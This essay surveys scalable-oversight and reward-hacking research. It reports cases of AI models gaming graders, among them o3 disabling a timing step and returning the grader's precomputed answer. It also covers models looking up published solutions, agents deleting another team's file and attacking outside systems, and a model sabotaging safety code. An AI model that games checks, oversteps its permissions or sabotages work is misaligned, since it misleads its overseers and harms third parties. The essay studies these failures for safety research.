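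Dai raised a different problem that arises even with one user. People's judgement is reliable only in a limited range of situations, and a very capable agent might change the user's surroundings so much that the user's approval is no longer meaningful. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the agenda's scope because he thought aligning one agent with one user was the hardest technical part. Dai doubted the two problems could be separated. Suppose the user were a machine that had learned only part of what it values and answered at random about everything else. An agent that earned this user's approval by exploiting the random answers would count as aligned under a simple definition, though few people would accept that result.

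### Learning intentions since 2018

The premise that a model can learn people's intentions has held up well for everyday requests. By 2022 Leike was at OpenAI, where he wrote *Our approach to alignment research* with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a language model trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and wasn't always truthful. They also noted that language models learn a lot about human values from internet text, which supports the 2018 suggestion that capable systems might need less feedback.

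A more capable model doesn't necessarily understand better what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is the failure we would expect if a model had learned its grader's standards better than its user's.

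*TIGER* (2026) tested how well reward models predict a harder kind of preference, a researcher's taste in research ideas. Reward models trained on the choices of two doctoral researchers, one model for each, predicted that person's other choices with 77% and 80% accuracy. A model trained on the other researcher's choices did almost as well, at about 75% in both cases. Reward models trained on language models' choices were only 46% to 67% accurate.

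With only two people, these results can't show how much researchers' tastes differ in general. But they are relevant to recursive reward modelling, which relies on AI helpers not all making the same errors. In *TIGER*, a reward model trained on the choices of either Google's Gemini 3.7 or Anthropic's Haiku predicted the other model's choices about 91% of the time, but was much worse at predicting either person's. A majority vote among such helpers would therefore mostly repeat one opinion.

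### Whether judging is easier than doing

OpenAI's 2022 plan drew mainly on recursive reward modelling. Its most direct evidence came from a language model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries. People who saw these comments found 50% more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong. This increase doesn't show how many flaws they missed, because finding six instead of four is a 50% improvement whether the summary contains seven or 70.

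In the plan, OpenAI then applied the premise to alignment research. It expected AI systems to do more and more of this research while people reviewed it, and stated that judging such work was "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. It listed as one limitation that AI assistance could amplify the assistant's own biases. It also warned that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless they were aligned.

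Since about 2024, AI companies have trained language models extensively on problems whose answers a program can check without human judgement, such as those in mathematics and programming. The premise that judging work is easier than doing it is strongest here, because a program can test code in seconds that took hours to write. But these checks are a return to hand-written reward functions, with the loopholes that reward modelling was meant to avoid.

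Progress has been fast where such checks exist. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better on verifiable tasks than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced them significantly.

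People still have to decide what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI systems the safety tasks that anyone can score, but notes that some questions can't be scored this way, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. Work without a simple score has been harder for AI in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

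The most direct test of AI help with judging safety research is a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They used a language model to write proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five and the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

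Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, and would get 55 or more (60%) about one time in 25. Fable 5 was the best of many models, so its result is weak evidence that any of them could do the task. It did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. Baig and colleagues think that on the other pairs, models may pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

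The comparison with people makes the researchers look somewhat better than they are. Before any discussion, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. On LessWrong, one of *TASTE*'s authors accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. The models had no such discussion, and the researchers spent less than an hour on each label. There is also no independent answer to check against, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether they are right.

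The 53% is at least as worrying for OpenAI's 2022 plan as the models' scores. The plan left reviewing to people because reviewing was supposed to be the easy part, but here experienced people, judging alone, could hardly agree. The result does less damage to the 2018 premise, which concerned outcomes, because a finished experiment gives a reviewer much more evidence than a proposal does.

Judging was also difficult in other tests from 2026. In *rTaste*, AI agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted the results and chose among their own proposals. They were worse at judging the experiments than at proposing them. As far as the test could show, their choices were no better than the experiment they had written first. This is the opposite of what the premise implies, though again only for work that nobody has yet done.

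The agents' proposals weren't especially good either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six language models with papers that researchers published later. Experts who didn't know which were which thought the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their chances of success. A hurried reviewer can see good presentation at once, but may need to run the experiment to find out whether an idea works.

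Written criteria might make AI judges more reliable, because they break a judgement into smaller parts, as the novelist's assistant does. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared an AI judge that used such criteria with one that didn't, both assessing attempts to replicate published research. When the two disagreed, people sided with the first judge 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

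The UK government's AI Security Institute still lists scalable oversight among the problems it wants researchers to solve. It asks in particular for benchmarks on tasks with no single verifiable answer, such as research advice.

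## Whether a faulty reward is a bug or a safety problem

The research programmes of 2015 to 2018 all assumed that a faulty reward function is more than an ordinary bug. Many people who trained agents thought it was just a bug, and that a designer who got a bad result could find the mistake in the reward, correct it and train again.

### The practical view

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, described this work from experience. He was annoyed when OpenAI published its post about the boat race, because he thought it was "blindingly obvious" that an agent does strange things when its reward is wrong. He later conceded that the post was good, since he couldn't find a more compelling video. He was also sick of stories about superhuman machines that make paperclips, when present-day examples were easy to find.

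His larger complaint was that agents learn badly even from a good reward. One simulated two-legged robot was rewarded for moving forward quickly, and learned to do so while lying on its back. The reward favoured running, but the robot had picked up a clumsy habit early and never dropped it. Someone who sees failures like this regularly has little reason to rank reward hacking as the main danger.

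Irpan also described a case in which the usual process worked. Researchers at Salesforce trained models to write summaries and rewarded them for their scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The model with the highest score produced sentence fragments. The researchers read its summaries and used a different model.

Another of Irpan's stories is less reassuring. A researcher rewarded a simulated robot hand for how far it drove a nail into a hole, expecting it to use a hammer. The robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard this story second-hand, but much the same thing happened with Krcah's jumping creatures. Irpan called adjusting rewards in this way "a very unfulfilling fight" and said he had never learned anything from it. If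 designers learn nothing from one repair that helps with the next, experience won't make the problem go away.

### The argument from general causes

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues granted that designers can often fix a simple system's objective. But they traced bad objectives to general causes that careful designers would keep running into.

Rogero recounts an example from OpenAI, where a reward model gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, until several mentioned goblins excessively. Feedback loops are one of the six causes on the 2016 list, and this one occurred at one of the most experienced companies in the field.

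Faulty rewards are a safety problem only if capable agents exploit the flaws at least as much as weak ones do, developers can't reliably find and close the flaws in time, and the results can be worse than a failed task. The goblins did no serious damage. General causes alone don't make faulty rewards a safety problem, because memory errors in software have general causes too, and programmers manage those errors with individual repairs and better tools.

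### Capability and hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt systematically tested the claim about capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each faulty reward, then scored them on the true one.

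In one traffic task, the true reward depended on how long people took to commute, and the faulty one on the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks steered a car from a side road onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Stopping the car can raise the faulty reward. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second, and letting one more in slows all 21 to 28. If the extra car stays still instead, its passengers never finish their commute, but the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21 ≈ 28.6 metres per second, which is higher.

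| Kind of error | Example | Reward functions tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right measures, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same thing | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Right measure, too small an area | Speed only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

In these tests, rewards that measured the wrong thing usually caused harm, while rewards that gave the right measures the wrong weights caused little. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly when the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A developer who extrapolated from tests on a small network would not have predicted the drop.

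The other four reward functions did no such harm. In Riverraid, with a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also earned more points in the real game, though some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving while the clock ran. The nine reward functions show that greater capability can make things worse, and that the change may be abrupt. They can't show how often this happens, because there are only nine and all were deliberately faulty.

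The CoastRunners agent had no idea what a race was, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is strong evidence that even a system that understands its designer's intentions may not follow them. METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a calculation. The model wrote a program that disabled a step needed to time it properly, then found the answer the grader had already computed and returned it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

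On another task, METR varied the instructions and ran o3 20 times with each version. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original wording and in 19 (95%) when the instructions asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The difference is too small to show that this request made cheating more likely, but the request didn't help. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs. METR acknowledges that this scenario was contrived and that o3 may have noticed.

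People who attempted the same tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. It did catch a few using simpler tricks that weren't available to the models, such as starting the clock late.

### Rates of cheating in 2025 and 2026

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in at least 30% on a second set. On one task in the second set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The tasks in that set were harder, and o3 could see the whole scoring program, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier.

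Cybersecurity tests from 2026 also found high rates of cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, each with a hidden string of text to find, under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models appeared to solve 41.5% of the challenges, but they solved only 26.1% without cheating, for instance by looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A rule in plain language therefore helps more than METR's experience with o3 suggested, but it doesn't eliminate cheating.

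The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for a link between cheating and capability. It reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concluded that training methods matter a good deal.

The widest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the models.

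| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of these figures come from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, who also reports considerable uncertainty. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, as when an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have called the deletion a side effect.

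Even so, cheating rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% are hard to reconcile with the idea that training capable systems by reinforcement learning inevitably makes them cheat. Some of the most capable models cheated least. Newer models also tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models scored below 20%. (Gemini 3.8 Flash may be a poor baseline for Google, since "Flash" is its name for smaller, cheaper models.) The most likely explanation is that developers worked on the problem and reduced it, as one would expect on the practical view.

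This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who kept each faulty reward fixed as the networks grew, so nothing counteracted the effect of capability. Companies, however, change the rewards, the tasks and the rest of the training from one model to the next. Greater capability seems to make a given flaw more harmful, but developers can more than compensate, at least for the kinds of cheating that testers know how to recognise.

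### Finding the flaws in time

Treating a faulty reward as a bug to be fixed depends on somebody noticing the fault. A score a hundred times too high is easy to notice, but METR found that telling a clever optimisation from a hack often took specialist knowledge and a close reading of the code. It expected this to get harder as models improve. Asking the model is no substitute for this checking, because in AISI's tests, models that had tried to cheat described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

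METR therefore recommends repairing the scoring program whenever someone catches a hack, rather than punishing the model. Punishment may teach a model to cheat less visibly, while a repair removes the reward for that particular hack. This is the same fight that Irpan found unfulfilling, on a much larger scale.

Anthropic was doing the same in September 2026, after its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment that serious. The company said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Anthropic has an interest in this view, since it was also asking for slower AI development, but the view also reflects poorly on its own methods.

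Teams of agents add a complication that nobody faced in 2018. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a fresh problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. So when agents share a record, someone has to catch a cheat and also remove it before the others read it.

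### From cheating to wider misalignment

Most reward hacking is a nuisance. METR described the cheating it saw as relatively benign, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Reward Hacking in the Wild collects unverified complaints about AI agents. Users reported no real damage or a recoverable loss in about 79% of them, and severe or irreversible harm in 3.4%. These figures cover all the misbehaviour in the collection, of which reward hacking is a small part.

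Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to get a high score on a cybersecurity test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. The test's objective was faulty in the ordinary sense, because it rewarded the answer regardless of how the agents got it.

A less obvious danger is that learning to cheat may teach a model something more general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model that had only been trained to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because those cheats worked on them.

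The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour, although training had not rewarded that behaviour. It stated harmful goals and cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary training from human feedback, on conversations, repaired only part of this. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three countermeasures did work:

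- The researchers could stop the model from cheating in the first place.
- They could use a wider variety of situations in the training from human feedback.
- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks.

The last of these, *inoculation prompting*, tells the model that cheating is allowed. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the text a model first learns from, in which cheating goes together with other bad conduct. Rewarding a model for cheating it understands to be forbidden therefore strengthens the other bad conduct too. If the instructions permit cheating, it no longer implies other bad conduct.

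This result is the best evidence that a faulty reward can be a safety problem in its own right, since the harm spread to situations where the faulty reward didn't apply. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that were easy to exploit. Their remedies take fairly little effort, so a developer who knows about the effect can do a good deal about it.

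### Goals that differ from the reward

Another objection is that even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because a trained system may end up pursuing something else. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that earns high reward. If the network it finds is itself a planner with a goal, that goal only has to produce high reward during training. They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans use contraception. They called the match between the reward and the designer's intentions *outer alignment*, and the match between the system's own goal and the reward *inner alignment*. DeepMind's 2018 concept of the reward-result gap partly overlaps with these ideas.

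In 2019 this argument had no clear example. Lauro Langosco and colleagues supplied one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun. The agent earned its reward for reaching a coin, which is what the designers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other.

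Later that year Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and lost reward at every step.

This can fairly be called one more bug when the designer can foresee which difference from the training data will matter. In CoinRun, it is easy to see that the coin never moves, and Langosco's group found that the agent did much better if the coin was somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. But Alice's robot ran into lava because she hadn't anticipated it. In a medical example from OpenAI, an image classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease, though its results looked right on the training data.

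Alex Turner went further in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). Researchers often talk as though an agent wants reward, and AIXI does maximise reward by definition. A trained network need not. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each update to the network's parameters θ is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where a is the action the agent took in state s, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action, R is the reward that followed and α is the learning rate. Reward sets the size and direction of the change. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to seek it.

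Suppose a robot can earn reward in two ways. If it puts rubbish in a bin, a person presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. If it presses the button itself, it gets 1,000. At first it is equally likely to do either, and it happens to use the bin. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the simplest kind of policy, the probability of using the bin rises from 50% to about 62%. The reward of 1,000 has no effect because the robot hasn't tried the button. Turner thought that an agent that had come to care about tidying might never want to try it, much as not everyone who has heard of heroin seeks it out.

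If the robot presses the button once, even by accident, the same formula makes another press almost certain. So Turner's argument holds only until an agent tries the hack, and the models of 2025 and 2026 had clearly tried many. His account still fits them in another way, since o3, as METR points out, received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. It cheated there because training had made cheating a habit, or because it had learned to try to satisfy graders.

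Behaviour alone doesn't usually separate those two explanations, since both predict cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study of OpenAI models, separates them by changing what a model believes. The researchers trained models on invented documents in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want, then tested which the models followed. Versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run often followed the grader, and did so more as training went on. A second model, deliberately trained to hack rewards, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86%, compared with 33% before that training.

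Some models do come to pursue something close to reward, so the title of Turner's essay is too strong as a general rule. His more careful claim, that this is one of several possible outcomes of training, still holds. The o3 run included no safety training, so the result may not apply to the models that people use.

Inoculation prompting is good evidence for that careful claim. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model the same faulty reward with and without permission to cheat. It cheated in both cases but behaved very differently elsewhere, so the reward function alone did not determine what the model learned to value. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun. Designers can limit the damage from a faulty reward by other means, but the model will still pass the tests without writing working code, and only a better reward can fix that.
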